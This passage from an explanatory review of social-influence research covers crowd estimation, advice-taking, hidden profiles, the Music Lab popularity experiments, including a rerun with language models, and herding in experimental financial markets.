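| All move halfway to 105 | 87.5, 97.5, 112.5, 122.5 | 105 | 206.25 | 181.25 | 25 |
| Three move halfway to 140 | 105, 115, 130, 140 | 122.5 | 687.5 | 181.25 | 506.25 |

If everyone moves towards the average, all four people improve and the average stays at 105. If they move towards 140, the average ends up 22.5 too high instead of 5. The variance falls by the same amount in both cases, so a loss of diversity does no harm in itself. The error of the average depends on which number people converge on.

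When the others move halfway to 140, the first speaker's estimate gets 62.5 per cent of the weight in the new average, and each of the other estimates gets 12.5 per cent. If the person who said 90 had spoken first, the average would have become 97.5, which is closer to the truth than the original 105. If any of the other three had spoken first, the average would have become less accurate.

### Convergence without improvement

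Lorenz and colleagues recruited 144 students in Zürich and divided them into 12 sessions of 12. Each student sat in a separate cubicle and answered six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006. They answered each question five times and earned money for every estimate within 40 per cent of the truth, with more for closer ones. Between rounds, they saw nothing for two of the questions, the average of the group's previous estimates for two, and everybody's estimates for the other two. They earned nothing for agreeing with others, which makes normative influence unlikely.

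Most people guessed too low, and a few guessed far too high. Switzerland had 184 inhabitants per square kilometre, but the first guesses averaged 2,644. Lorenz and colleagues therefore scored each group by its geometric mean, calculated by averaging the logarithms of the estimates and converting back. The geometric mean of 10, 100 and 1,000 is 100, while their ordinary average is 370. The geometric mean of the first guesses about population density was 132.

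When students could see others' estimates, the estimates converged strongly, but the error of the geometric mean fell only slightly. Lorenz and colleagues concluded that influence had cut diversity without making the group more accurate. They also scored how centrally the truth lay among each group's estimates. For a group of 12, the score runs from 0, when the truth lies outside the range, to 6, when it lies in the middle. Influence lowered the score by about one. The four people in the table illustrate this, since the truth lies in the middle of their first estimates but below all four once they have moved towards 140. Anyone who asked such a group for a range of plausible values would get a misleading one.

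Students who had seen others' estimates also became more confident, which Lorenz and colleagues treat as a false sense of accuracy. That seems only partly right, because a typical student had some reason to be more confident. If the variance falls a lot and the squared error of the average hardly changes, the identity implies that the average squared error of the individuals has fallen, so a typical student was more accurate than before. Students would be wrong, however, to treat 12 similar answers as 12 independent ones, an error called correlation neglect.

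### Equal and unequal influence

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, tested whether the effect depends on who sees whom. Online groups of 40 estimated things like the calories in a meal or the percentage of a crowd wearing hats. Everyone answered once alone, then had two chances to revise, and was paid more for more accurate answers. In 13 groups, each member was connected to four others and saw their average estimate. In another 13, one person was connected to all the others, who saw only that person's estimate. Members of eight control groups could revise their answers without seeing anyone else's.

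The table gives the error of each group's ordinary average, measured in standard deviations of the first answers to the question. For groups with a central person, it separates questions where that person's estimate was on the same side of the average as the truth from questions where it was on the other side.

| What members saw | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.69 | 0.68 |
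| The average of four others | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| A central person on the truth's side | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| A central person on the other side | 0.84 | 1.01 |

In the equal groups, the average estimate became more accurate in 12 of 13 cases, even though the spread of estimates fell by more than 40 per cent. The typical individual's error fell from 0.99 to 0.76.

If everyone moved the same fraction of the way towards the others, the average of an equal group would not change, as in the worked example. The average improved because people with better first estimates moved less. If the person who said 90 stays put and the other three move halfway to 105, the estimates become 87.5, 90, 112.5 and 122.5, and their average falls from 105 to about 103. Participants did not know how accurate they were, but among those whose estimates were equally far from the ones they saw, the less accurate tended to revise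 more (a correlation of 0.25).

When a group had a central person, the result depended on where that person's estimate happened to fall. A central person could improve the group's estimate while being less accurate than the group. For example, if the group's average is 105 and the truth is 100, a central person who says 90 has twice the average's error but still pulls the average toward the truth. Choosing a good central person in advance would have been hard, because people who did well on one kind of question were hardly more likely to do well on another. The correlations between their errors were 0.04 for questions about amounts and 0.03 for questions about percentages.

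### Why the results differ

The results of the two experiments conflict less than they first appear to. In both, estimates converged and individuals improved. The students in Zürich all saw the same information about each other, so their groups resembled Becker and colleagues' equal networks, and their collective error fell a little. With only 24 group answers in each condition, Lorenz and colleagues could easily have missed a gain as small as the one in the equal networks, which was about a tenth of the initial error.

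The effect of seeing others' estimates also depends on how the first estimates are distributed. Lorenz and colleagues showed some students the ordinary average, which a few huge guesses had pushed far above the truth, but measured the group's accuracy by the geometric mean, which was slightly too low on every question. When students moved towards the average they saw, the geometric mean therefore moved towards the truth. They note that other questions might give a different result.

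Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, developed this into a general explanation. In their model, a group with one influential member, chosen at random, arrives at this estimate:

group estimate = ω × influential member's estimate + (1 − ω) × average of all estimates

Here ω runs from 0, when everyone counts equally, to 1, when one person decides. In the earlier example, moving halfway to 140 corresponds to an ω of one half. If the first estimates are roughly symmetrical around the truth, an influential member mostly makes the group's estimate worse. But if a few people are wildly wrong, the ordinary average is poor and a randomly chosen member is probably one of the sensible majority, so giving one member more influence can help.

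Suppose nine people correctly say 100 and a tenth says 10,000. The average is 1,090. With an ω of one third, the group's estimate improves to 760 if the influential member is one of the nine, so unequal influence helps in nine of the ten possible cases.

Almaatouq and colleagues tested the model on data from four earlier experiments, including the two described here, with 2,885 people in 99 groups. For each question, they measured whether a lopsided or a symmetrical curve better fitted the first estimates. Groups with more unequal influence did better on questions with lopsided estimates, which were more common, and worse on questions with symmetrical ones.

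This explains why studies of different questions reach different conclusions, but it only weakly supports putting one person in charge. The model measures how often unequal influence brings a group closer to the truth, but not by how much. In the example with ten people, one time in ten the influential member is the person who said 10,000, and the group's estimate rises to 4,060. As a result, the average squared error is twice what it would be with equal influence. Almaatouq and colleagues acknowledge that the right measure depends on the application.

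Whether members see every estimate or only a summary seems to matter less than who influences whom. Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021), in *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence*, found similar gains in accuracy whether people saw all the estimates or only their average. Agranov, Gillen and Persitz (2026), in *Behavioral and Structural Barriers to Information Aggregation in Networks*, ran experiments in which people repeatedly guessed an unknown fact from a private signal and their neighbours' past guesses. Some of the networks could not have combined the members' information even if everyone had reasoned perfectly. Participants also reacted too little to new information and copied better-informed neighbours too seldom, which made the results worse.

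### How much weight do people give to advice?

Copying too seldom is also the usual finding when one person receives one estimate from someone else. Psychologists measure the response like this:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 students for the dates of 15 historical events, showed them another student's answer to each question, and let them revise. The students earned a bonus for accurate final answers. On average they gave the advice a weight of 0.27, where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means adopting it, and 28 of the 30 gave it an average weight below one half. In the sample question, a person who thinks the Suez Canal opened in 1905 learns that an adviser said 1830. A weight of 0.27 would move that person to about 1885. Weighting both answers equally would give 1867 or 1868,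 and the canal opened in 1869.

If two people are equally well informed and their errors are independent, each should give the other's estimate a weight of one half. Yaniv's students received answers drawn at random from similar students, so on average they had no reason to favour their own. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 data sets from 17,296 people, who gave advice an average weight of 0.39. The weight was 0.32 when the description of the adviser suggested low quality, 0.37 when it was neutral and 0.48 when it suggested high quality. The true figures are probably lower, since there were signs of publication bias and researchers usually record a move away from the advice as a weight of zero.

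This reluctance reduces accuracy less than one might expect when there is only one adviser. If two estimates are equally good, independent and unbiased, giving the adviser's a weight of one half reduces the typical error by 29 per cent, while a weight of 0.39 reduces it by 28 per cent and 0.27 by 22 per cent. However, people can produce the same average weight by ignoring some advice completely and copying the rest, and they then gain nothing from combining estimates. In *Own and others' confidence in social information use* (Gradassi, van den Bos and Molleman, 2026), people who had estimated the number of animals in a picture moved part of the way towards another participant's answer 72 per cent of the time, kept their own answer 19 per cent of the time and copied the other answer 9 per cent of the time.

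Giving advice too little weight loses much more accuracy when there are many advisers. Someone with eight advisers as good as themselves should give them 8/9 of the weight in total, which would cut the typical error to a third. But Yaniv and colleagues (2012) report that people give others' opinions about the same total weight whether there are two, four or eight advisers. With a total weight of 0.39 on eight advisers, the error would fall only to about 63 per cent of its original size.

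Yaniv attributes the reluctance to people knowing the reasons for their own opinion but not for the adviser's. This fits the finding that students who knew more gave advice less weight, as they should under Bayes' rule. Students also gave less weight to advice that was far from their own estimates. A very different answer suggests that somebody has made a mistake, but it doesn't show who.

In *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000), people judged advisers on their record, and an adviser could lose a good reputation more easily than gain one. But ignorance of the adviser's quality can't fully explain why people undervalue advice. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026), 89 people judged which way a cloud of dots was moving and then saw a simulated adviser's judgement. They adapted to advisers of different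 quality but relied on themselves more than a perfect Bayesian reasoner would have, even when the experimenters told them how accurate they and the adviser were. They lost the most accuracy this way when the adviser was good.

When people don't know how accurate someone has been in the past, they use that person's confidence as a clue. In Gradassi and colleagues' experiment with animals, participants gave the other person's estimate an average weight of 0.37, which rose to 0.50 when the participant was unsure and the other person was confident. In a second experiment, on predicting the 2020 US election result in each state, the figures were 0.30 and 0.37. Following a confident person is sensible if confidence goes with accuracy, but participants had no evidence that it did.

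Members who give little weight to others' estimates can protect a group from a bad first estimate. If the three others in the worked example had given the number 140 a weight of 0.3 instead of one half, the average would have risen to 115.5 instead of 122.5. Someone who discounts advice may lose a little accuracy but leave the group better informed, as does the person in a restaurant queue who follows their own signal.

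### What only one member knows

Members who share only their estimates waste some evidence, even if they weight all the estimates equally. Suppose four people have read the same report, each has also made one observation of their own, and all five pieces of evidence are equally reliable. Each person sensibly averages the report with their own observation. The average of the four estimates then gives the report half the weight and each observation an eighth, though each of the five should get a fifth. As a result, the average's typical error is 25 per cent larger than it needs to be. To do better, the members have to tell each other what they observed.

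Groups often fail to combine information that their members hold separately. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student president. When every member had read all the information, more than four in five groups chose the candidate the researchers had designed to be the best. In other groups, each member knew only some of that candidate's strengths, so the members had to combine their information to see that he was the best. Fewer than a quarter of these groups chose him.

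One reason is simple arithmetic. A group hears a fact if at least one person who knows it mentions it. If each person who knows a fact mentions it with probability *m*, independently of the others, and *n* people know it, then:

probability that the group hears the fact = 1 − (1 − *m*)^*n*

With an *m* of 0.3, a group of three has a 66 per cent chance of hearing a fact that all of them know, and a 30 per cent chance of hearing a fact that only one of them knows. Suppose candidate A has six strengths, of which each member knows a different two, and candidate B has three strengths that everyone knows. Each member starts out preferring B, by three strengths to two. In discussion they will mention an average of 2.0 of B's strengths and 1.8 of A's, so the conversation slightly favours B even if everyone is honest.

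People also tend to argue for the option they already prefer, so they repeat the facts that made everyone prefer it. Anyone who becomes surer of B after hearing a colleague repeat one of B's three strengths is counting the same fact twice, an error called correlation neglect.

*Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 hidden-profile studies covering 3,189 groups. Groups mentioned far more of the information that everyone had than of the information that only one member had. Groups with scattered information were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups in which everyone had all of it. Groups that shared more of the scattered information made better decisions. Because the researchers deliberately arranged the facts to make members' first impressions wrong, the results show how badly discussion can fail but give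 little indication of how often it does.

### When discussion beats averaging

Discussion did much better in a series of experiments where the evidence was not arranged to mislead. Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues (2026), in *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, asked 500 people eight general-knowledge questions with numerical answers. Groups of four then discussed half of the questions in a chatroom and tried to agree on an answer to each. The agreed answers had an average error of 0.72 on a standardized scale, compared with 1.18 for the averages of the same groups' first estimates. Averaging the answers of 8 groups also gave a smaller error than averaging the first estimates of 32 individuals.

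The groups must have done more than combine their first estimates evenly. Some mostly traded numbers, but others broke the problem into parts. To estimate the height of the Eiffel Tower, for instance, a group could compare it to a building of 100 storeys, guess 3.5 metres per storey, and arrive at 350 metres without anyone mentioning a first estimate. Groups that relied more on this method had smaller errors, although their members had been no more accurate beforehand.

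Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues then told 30 groups to break the problems into parts and another 30 to share and combine their estimates. Groups that broke the problems down gave answers better than 73 per cent of their members' first estimates, compared with 63 per cent for groups that combined estimates. The evidence that breaking the problems down also led to a smaller average error is weaker, because the difference was modest and only just statistically significant, and the comparison covers 129 of the 179 conversations, presumably those that ended in agreement.

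In a further experiment with 160 people, those who used the method in groups of four reduced their errors more than those who used it alone. Group members more often wrote that a figure was too high or too low, and people who did so more later gave better answers. Breaking a problem into parts gives a group several small assumptions to check, and one member may know that a storey is taller than 3 metres with no idea how tall the tower is.

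## How long does an early, accidental lead in popularity last?

Download counts, bestseller lists and star ratings show people what earlier customers chose. If a few early listeners happen to like an ordinary song, it moves up the chart, and later listeners may pick it for that reason. Sales records can't show whether a particular hit succeeded this way or because it was good, since they cover only one history. To find out, researchers would have to run the same market several times from the same start.

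### Eight runs of one market

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, ran an experiment on a website called Music Lab. Between October 2004 and March 2005, 14,341 visitors, mostly young Americans, saw 48 songs by little-known bands. They could play any song, rate it and then download it for free. The researchers randomly assigned each visitor to a group that saw only the names of the bands and songs, or to one of eight "worlds" that also saw how often people in their own world had downloaded each song. All counts started at zero, and visitors did not know that other worlds existed.

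Each of the two experiments had about 700 people per world and 1,400 in the independent group. Experiment 1 displayed the songs in a grid in random order. Experiment 2 listed them in one column, with the most downloaded song at the top in the eight worlds.

A song's market share is its share of all downloads in its world. The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all songs have equal shares and close to 1 when one song takes everything:

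Gini coefficient = average difference in share between two randomly drawn songs / (2 × average share)

Four songs with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent have a Gini coefficient of 0.25. The researchers measured a song's unpredictability by comparing its shares in different worlds. A song with shares of 2, 5 and 8 per cent in three worlds has an unpredictability of 4 percentage points, the average of the differences between each pair of worlds (3, 3 and 6). Two groups that never influenced each other would also differ a little by chance, so the researchers estimated that difference by splitting the independent group into random halves 1,000 times.

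Inequality and unpredictability were both higher in the worlds with counts, and higher again when the songs were ranked. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) recalculates the human figures as a benchmark for language models. It gives a Gini coefficient of 0.19 for independent listeners, with increases of 0.15 for counts alone and 0.31 for ranking. Salganik and colleagues found that the songs independent listeners liked best rarely did badly and the ones they liked least rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. They suggest that experts fail to predict hits because the songs and the audience do not determine the outcome. *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) reports similar results from a third experiment, with 2,930 mostly older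 people.

It was reasonable for visitors to use the counts, because half of them played no more than one song, and a song that other people had downloaded was more likely to appeal to them than a random one. Visitors had to play a song before downloading it, so each download also reflected somebody's own taste, unlike a choice made in an information cascade. But the counts did not show how many people had tried each song. If 100 people play one song and 20 download it, while 20 people play another and 10 download it, the first has twice as many downloads even though its listeners were less than half as likely to download it.

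The ranked list made the earliest visitors especially influential, even though the first 30 people in a world made only about 40 downloads in total. When visitors saw counts but no ranking, those 30 people's choices correlated weakly with later market shares (0.32), and the independent group's choices correlated much more strongly (0.74). With ranking, the first 30 people's choices predicted later shares better (0.72) than the independent group's did (0.56).

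### One vote, one donation

In *Social influence bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor tested whether accidental leads matter on a real website by changing the ratings of comments on a news site at random. MIT News reports that the experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months. A single false up-vote made further positive ratings 32 per cent more likely, and the final ratings of these comments were 25 per cent higher on average. If 50 in 1,000 readers would otherwise have voted for a comment, 66 would do so after a false up-vote. A false vote can therefore have a lasting effect even if very few readers respond to it.

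Other readers corrected false down-votes, so an accidental lead lasted longer than an accidental setback, at least on a site where people tended to vote up.

In 2014 van de Rijt, Kang and colleagues gave out arbitrary successes on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, the review site Epinions, Wikipedia and the petition site Change.org. They wanted to separate the effects of luck and copying from those of quality that only gradually becomes visible (Healy 2014, *Success breeds success up to a point*). On Kickstarter, 70 per cent of projects that received an initial donation from the researchers attracted more, compared with 39 per cent of those without one (Gaskell, *Success breeds success with crowdfunding*).

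Further gifts added much less than the first. In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (van de Rijt, 2019), projects given four donations later received 8.16 times as many donations as projects given none, but only 1.91 times as many as projects given one. The first gift therefore multiplied later donations by about 4.3, while the difference between one gift and four could have been chance. The gifts had no detectable effect on how many projects reached their funding goal. Most projects without a gift attracted no donations at all, so even eight times the average was probably not much money.

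Effects elsewhere were smaller. Good product reviews that started with four positive ratings later received 1.19 times as many positive ratings as reviews that started with none, and slightly fewer than reviews that started with one. On Change.org, 66 per cent of petitions given a dozen signatures gained at least one more, against 52 per cent of the others, but the effect on the rate of signing was not statistically significant. Van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues (2016) repeated the test with 400 closely matched petitions and a wider range of added signatures, and found that the more signatures they gave a petition, the more it later attracted.

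*Reinforcement generates systematic differences without heterogeneity* (2025) describes the effect of the arbitrary successes as a multiplier that stayed mostly stable over time. A project attracting donations at twice the rate of its rivals kept doing so, but its advantage did not grow to three or four times the rate.

### When does a lead correct itself?

Suppose people choose between A and B, and most would choose B if they knew nothing about earlier choices. By accident, A gets ahead. Van de Rijt's condition for A to stay ahead permanently is:

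probability that the next person chooses A ≥ share of earlier people who chose A

If 95 per cent of earlier people chose A and the next people choose it 80 per cent of the time, they are copying heavily, but A's share still falls. The people after them see a weaker lead and copy it less. A bad choice gets locked in only if later people choose it at least as often as earlier people did.

Van de Rijt checked several earlier experiments against this condition. In each one, popularity influenced people, but not enough.

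| What people chose between | Share of the earlier support that favoured one option | Share of later choices that favoured it |
|---|---|---|
| Two urns, with most earlier guesses wrong | 90% | 77% |
| Kickstarter projects given four donations or one | 80% | 66% |
| Petitions with over a million signatures or under 100 | 99% | 52% |
| Two glasses of the same wine, with false ratings | 100% | 66% |
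| A wine with vinegar in it and one without, with false ratings | 88% | 17% |

The condition says whether a lead will disappear but not when. To see how much this matters, suppose each person's chance of choosing A is a weighted average, with weight *w* on A's current share and 1 − *w* on the share A would have if nobody saw any counts. Call the difference between these two shares A's excess. On average it shrinks roughly like this, where *n*₀ is the number of choices made when the lead arose and *n* is the number made so far:

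excess now = starting excess × (*n*₀ / *n*)^(1 − *w*)

Suppose 95 of the first 100 people choose A, though only 15 per cent would choose it without seeing the counts. B overtakes A after about 520 choices if *w* is ½, and after about 390,000 if *w* is 0.9. Both leads are self-correcting by van de Rijt's condition, but the second would last longer than most products do. Under the formula, old leads fade slowly because each new choice is a smaller part of the total, so the early lead still affects the count long after people have stopped adding to the lead.

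### Did the Music Lab worlds correct themselves?

Van de Rijt split the downloads in each Music Lab world into an earlier and a later half, and compared the order of the songs in each half with their order in the independent group. A rank correlation of 1 means the orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. Even if people ignored the download counts, the correlation would be below 1, because each half had only about ten downloads per song. The table therefore includes samples of a similar size from the independent group for comparison. The results for the eight worlds are averaged.

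| Whose downloads | Earlier half | Later half |
|---|---|---|
| Worlds with counts, random order | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Independent samples for comparison | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Worlds with counts, ranked order | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Independent samples for comparison | 0.83 | 0.75 |

When the songs were in random order, later visitors chose almost as if they had never seen the counts. When the songs were ranked, about two thirds of the gap closed, and in one of the eight worlds the match with independent taste got worse. Van de Rijt suggests that the first visitors often missed the best songs because they faced 48 unknown ones with no guidance. Later visitors tried the popular songs, which were usually good. If so, the counts helped people find songs they liked.

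This result can be reconciled with the original paper, in which inequality and unpredictability had levelled off by the end and Salganik and colleagues did not expect more visitors to change them much. Those measures concern the size of a song's success, while van de Rijt's concerns its rank. Suppose independent listeners give two songs 6 and 5 per cent of downloads. If the better song gets 12 per cent in one world and 8 per cent in another while its rival stays at 5, success is unequal and unpredictable, but the better song ranks first both times. Van de Rijt accepts that influence exaggerates differences in quality and disputes only that it reverses them for long.

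In an experiment published in 2008, Salganik and Watts deliberately reversed the popularity ranking of songs in two "worlds", or separate groups of visitors. After a start-up period, they showed the most popular song at the bottom with the lowest download count and the least popular at the top with the highest. People downloaded the falsely promoted songs more than they otherwise would have. But in van de Rijt's reanalysis, the false lead shrank for every pair of songs in which the swap had favoured the less appealing one. Among the later half of visitors, the song that had been first beat the one that had been last by 75 downloads to 74 in one world and by 99 to 58 in the other. The experiment stopped before all the pairs had recovered.

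To track how a false lead corrects over time, van de Rijt recruited 5,068 people online and asked them to choose between two options on seven questions, such as which wallpaper they preferred or which film star would make a better president. Between 31 and 41 per cent of people who saw no counts of earlier choices chose the less popular option. Most of the others saw counts that began with a false lead of about 93 per cent for that option. The first 100 people chose it about half the time and later people chose it less often, until the other option led on all seven questions. Over the whole experiment, the false lead raised the option's share by at most 4.5 percentage points.

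This is good evidence that popularity counts alone seldom keep a worse option ahead, but the conditions made an early lead easier to correct. People saw both options on the screen, could judge them at a glance, and received a dollar whatever they answered. Someone choosing a surgeon has much less evidence of their own and would reasonably give popularity more weight.

### When people see only what is popular

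Van de Rijt also ran a version in which each person saw only what two randomly chosen predecessors had picked. If both had picked the same option, the program recorded that option as the person's choice. On two of the seven questions, the worse option now stayed ahead permanently because fewer and fewer people had the chance to choose the better one, not because people had become more inclined to copy.

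Ranked lists have a similar but milder effect. Hashemi and colleagues note that Music Lab visitors strongly preferred songs near the top of the list even when the order was random, probably because few people look through 48 titles. Some of the ranked list's extra influence may therefore have come from reluctance to scroll rather than trust in other people's taste. A website owner could weaken an accidental lead by shuffling the list while still showing the counts.

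### Language models in the same market

Hashemi and colleagues reran Music Lab in October 2026 with 13 language models. Each simulated visitor had an invented age, country and taste in music, picked four of 48 titles, read the lyrics and decided which songs to recommend. For each model, the researchers measured how far the market shares in 16 worlds diverged from those of an independent group, with 0 meaning identical shares. On average, the models diverged about nine times as far as people had when shown counts, and four times as far when the songs were also ranked. More capable models diverged less. When songs were ranked, the rank correlation between capability and divergence was −0.85, and GPT-5 came close to the human figure. People's later choices moved back towards independent taste in 15 of 16 worlds, but the models' later choices didn't move consistently either way.

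The nine-fold and four-fold figures reflect differences between the experiments as well as between people and models. The models read the lyrics of newly generated songs without hearing any music, and recommended songs to others, while people listened to real bands and downloaded songs for themselves. People could also play as many songs as they liked. When the researchers let the models pick 12 titles instead of 4, average divergence with ranking fell by more than a third. Each world also contained copies of a single model, which may have made it easier for an early accident to spread. Comparing the models with each other is safer because they all did the same task. A fair comparison with people would need human volunteers to do that task too.

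## Does a moving market price stop traders from copying one another?

Dinner costs the same for everyone in the restaurant queue, however many people have already gone in. But a share's price rises when people buy and falls when they sell, so a trader who sees others buying has to pay more to join them. That higher price may already reflect everything she could learn from their purchases.

*Multidimensional Uncertainty and Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Avery and Zemsky, 1998) finds that the effect of a moving price on the cascade model depends on how many kinds of uncertainty there are in the market.

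### Why a trader's own signal still counts

Suppose a share is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability, and each trader has a private signal that is correct with probability 0.7. Traders arrive one at a time and can buy one share, sell one or stay out. They trade with a market maker, a dealer who buys from or sells to anyone at a quoted price. The market maker sees the trades but not the signals, and sets the price at the share's expected value given the trades so far.

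The price starts at 50. Ann has a good signal, values the share at 70 and buys. The market maker infers her signal and raises the price to 70. Bob also has a good signal, so he puts the odds that the share is worth 100 at 49 to 9. He values it at 84.5 and buys. The price then rises to 84.5.

Carol has a bad signal. It cancels one of the two good ones, so she values the share at 70 and sells at 84.5. With a good signal she would have valued it at 92.7 and bought. If the price had stayed at 50, buying would have been right whichever signal she had, as in the restaurant queue.

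The same reasoning works at any price. The price already reflects the odds from past trades. Carol multiplies those odds by 7/3 if her signal is good or by 3/7 if it is bad, so she always values the share above the price after a good signal and below it after a bad one. Every trade therefore reveals the trader's signal, no cascade can start, and the price tends towards the share's true value as more people trade.

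### When there may be no news at all

Carol and the market maker drew the same conclusions from the earlier trades because both knew the traders were informed. Avery and Zemsky showed that herding can return under event uncertainty, when the market maker does not know whether anything has happened to change the share's value.

Suppose there is only a 15 per cent chance that something has happened. If nothing has, the share is worth 50, and people buy, sell or stay out at random for reasons of their own. If something has, the share is worth 0 or 100, and 95 per cent of traders have a signal of precision 0.7. When *q* is the probability that a trader is informed, each purchase has this likelihood ratio:

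likelihood ratio of a purchase = (0.7*q* + (1 − *q*)/3) / (0.3*q* + (1 − *q*)/3)

For the market maker, *q* is 0.15 × 0.95, or about 0.14, and the ratio is only 1.17. Traders who have received a signal know that there is news, so for them *q* is 0.95 and the ratio is 2.26. The price therefore rises more slowly than informed traders' valuations.

| Purchases so far | Price | Value to a trader with a bad signal | Value to a trader with a good signal |
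|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 30 | 70 |
| 1 | 54 | 49 | 84 |
| 2 | 58 | 69 | 92 |

After two purchases, even a trader with a bad signal should buy, because she values the share at 69 and can buy it for 58. She is in a cascade, and copying is her most profitable choice.

This kind of herd does not last. Once everyone with a signal is buying, further purchases give traders no evidence about whether the share is worth 0 or 100, so the valuation of someone with a bad signal stays at 69. But continued buying makes the market maker more certain that there is news, so the price keeps rising. When it passes 69, traders with bad signals sell again. Avery and Zemsky found that herding with these two kinds of uncertainty need not distort prices, because the market maker takes into account how little the trades reveal during a herd. If the market maker is also unsure how good the traders' information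 is, herding can push the price well away from the share's value for a short time.

### What students did when the price moved

Records of real trading don't show private signals, so Cipriani and Guarino (2005), in *Herd Behavior in a Laboratory Financial Market*, created a market in which they knew every signal. They recruited 216 students in New York and London. In each session, twelve traders took turns to draw a chip from a bag in private as their signal, and 70 per cent of the chips were the colour that matched the share's true value. Each student then announced to the room whether they would buy, sell or not trade. In one version the price stayed at 50, and in another the experimenters updated it by Bayes' rule after every trade.

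The table covers decisions made when the numbers of purchases and sales differed by at least two. The first three rows cover students whose signal disagreed with the majority of earlier trades, and the last three cover students whose signal agreed.

| Student's signal | Decision | Fixed price | Moving price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against the majority | Traded with the majority | 52% | 12% |
| Against the majority | Stayed out | 26% | 42% |
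| Against the majority | Followed own signal | 22% | 46% |
| With the majority | Traded against the majority | 0% | 19% |
| With the majority | Stayed out | 1% | 18% |
| With the majority | Followed own signal | 99% | 63% |

The moving price nearly eliminated herding, as Avery and Zemsky's model predicts. Only 12 per cent of students whose signals contradicted the majority traded with it. Even they were probably not imitating, since students went against their signals 10 per cent of the time when purchases and sales were equal and there was no majority to copy. In another version, students saw the current price but not the earlier trades, and 24 per cent of those with a contrary signal still traded in the majority's direction.

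The model does not predict the other results for the moving price. Trading on one's signal is always profitable on average, yet students stayed out in 22 per cent of all decisions, and in 33 per cent when the lead was four or more. Cipriani and Guarino suggest that the size of the possible loss deterred them. Someone who buys at 84.5 will either gain 15.5 or lose 84.5. A good signal makes the chance of a gain 93 per cent, so buying is worth about 8 on average, but a student who thinks mostly about the worst case will decline. Drehmann, Oechssler and Roider ran a similar experiment over the internet and found that about as many people stayed out under a payment scheme designed to make people neutral towards risk, so ordinary risk aversion is probably not the reason.

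The other surprise was contrarian trading, in which people trade against both the market's past movement and their own signal. Nobody did this when the price was fixed, but when it moved, students did it in 19 per cent of the cases where it was possible. They sold despite a good signal because the price was high, or bought despite a bad one because it was low.

Herding adds to the influence of the first few trades, while contrarian trading reduces it and pulls the price back towards 50, even when the early traders were right. After all twelve trades, the price was on average 12 points from where it would have been if everyone had followed their signals, and more than 30 points away in 14 per cent of rounds.

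### Is contrarian trading a mistake?

Contrarian trading can be sensible if other people make mistakes. The experimenters' price rule assumed that every buyer had a good signal. Suppose that, because of careless trades, each purchase is only as informative as a signal of precision 0.6. After four purchases the price is 96.7, but the odds that the share has the high value are only about 5 to 1. For a trader with a good signal, the odds rise to about 12 to 1 and the share is worth about 92, so she should sell it for 96.7.

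Cipriani and Guarino estimated how often students made mistakes and recalculated which trades were profitable. None of the contrarian trades at a lead of two or three was justified, but 57 per cent were at a lead of four or five, and all were at six or more. When the price moved, trades that followed the majority against the student's own signal were not justified in this way. So people seem right to distrust an extreme price, but they start too early. Dasaratha and He's finding that people underestimate how accurate others are would explain this.

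Most of these results held in another version, where two students replaced the price rule as market makers and competed to offer the better price. They raised the price by an average of 13 points after the first purchase, where the rule would have added 20, but overall their prices were within 5.5 points of the rule's. Student traders followed the majority against their own signals 21 per cent of the time and made contrarian trades in 24 per cent of possible cases. Given the prices on offer, 46 per cent of those contrarian trades were the best choice.

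The first two rules also let people buy and sell at the same price, while real dealers charge buyers more than they pay sellers. When student market makers could set separate prices for buyers and sellers, contrarian trading fell to 10 per cent and the share of decisions to stay out rose to 35 per cent. Almost half of those decisions to stay out were sensible, because the market makers had set the two prices so far apart that trading was unprofitable.

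### Do professionals do better?

Four years later, Cipriani and Guarino (2009), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, repeated the test with 32 people who worked for financial institutions in London, and added event uncertainty. Before each trade, every participant stated what they would do with a good signal and with a bad one, and the computer then picked one person to trade. The two answers show directly whether a participant uses the signal, since a person who would buy in both cases is ignoring it.

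When news was certain, following one's own signal was always the best choice, and the professionals planned to do so in 46 per cent of decisions. In 20 per cent they planned to trade on one signal but not the other, in 19 per cent to make the same trade whatever their signal, and in 12 per cent not to trade at all. Few of them herded, but some were contrarian. Despite their experience, the professionals still made the errors that students made.

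Event uncertainty, with the same 15 and 95 per cent chances as in the worked example, made herding profitable in some situations. The professionals herded more than before, but less than the model predicts. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) reproduces figures showing that the share of decisions to make the same trade regardless of signal fell from 19 to 12 per cent. In a revised version, Hansen and Lee (2026) estimated by simulation that herding was the best choice in about 40 per cent of decisions, and that the professionals herded in roughly a tenth of those, or about 4 per cent of all decisions. They also estimated contrarian trading at 2.4 per cent, whereas Cipriani and Guarino, who had the original data, report that it disappeared.

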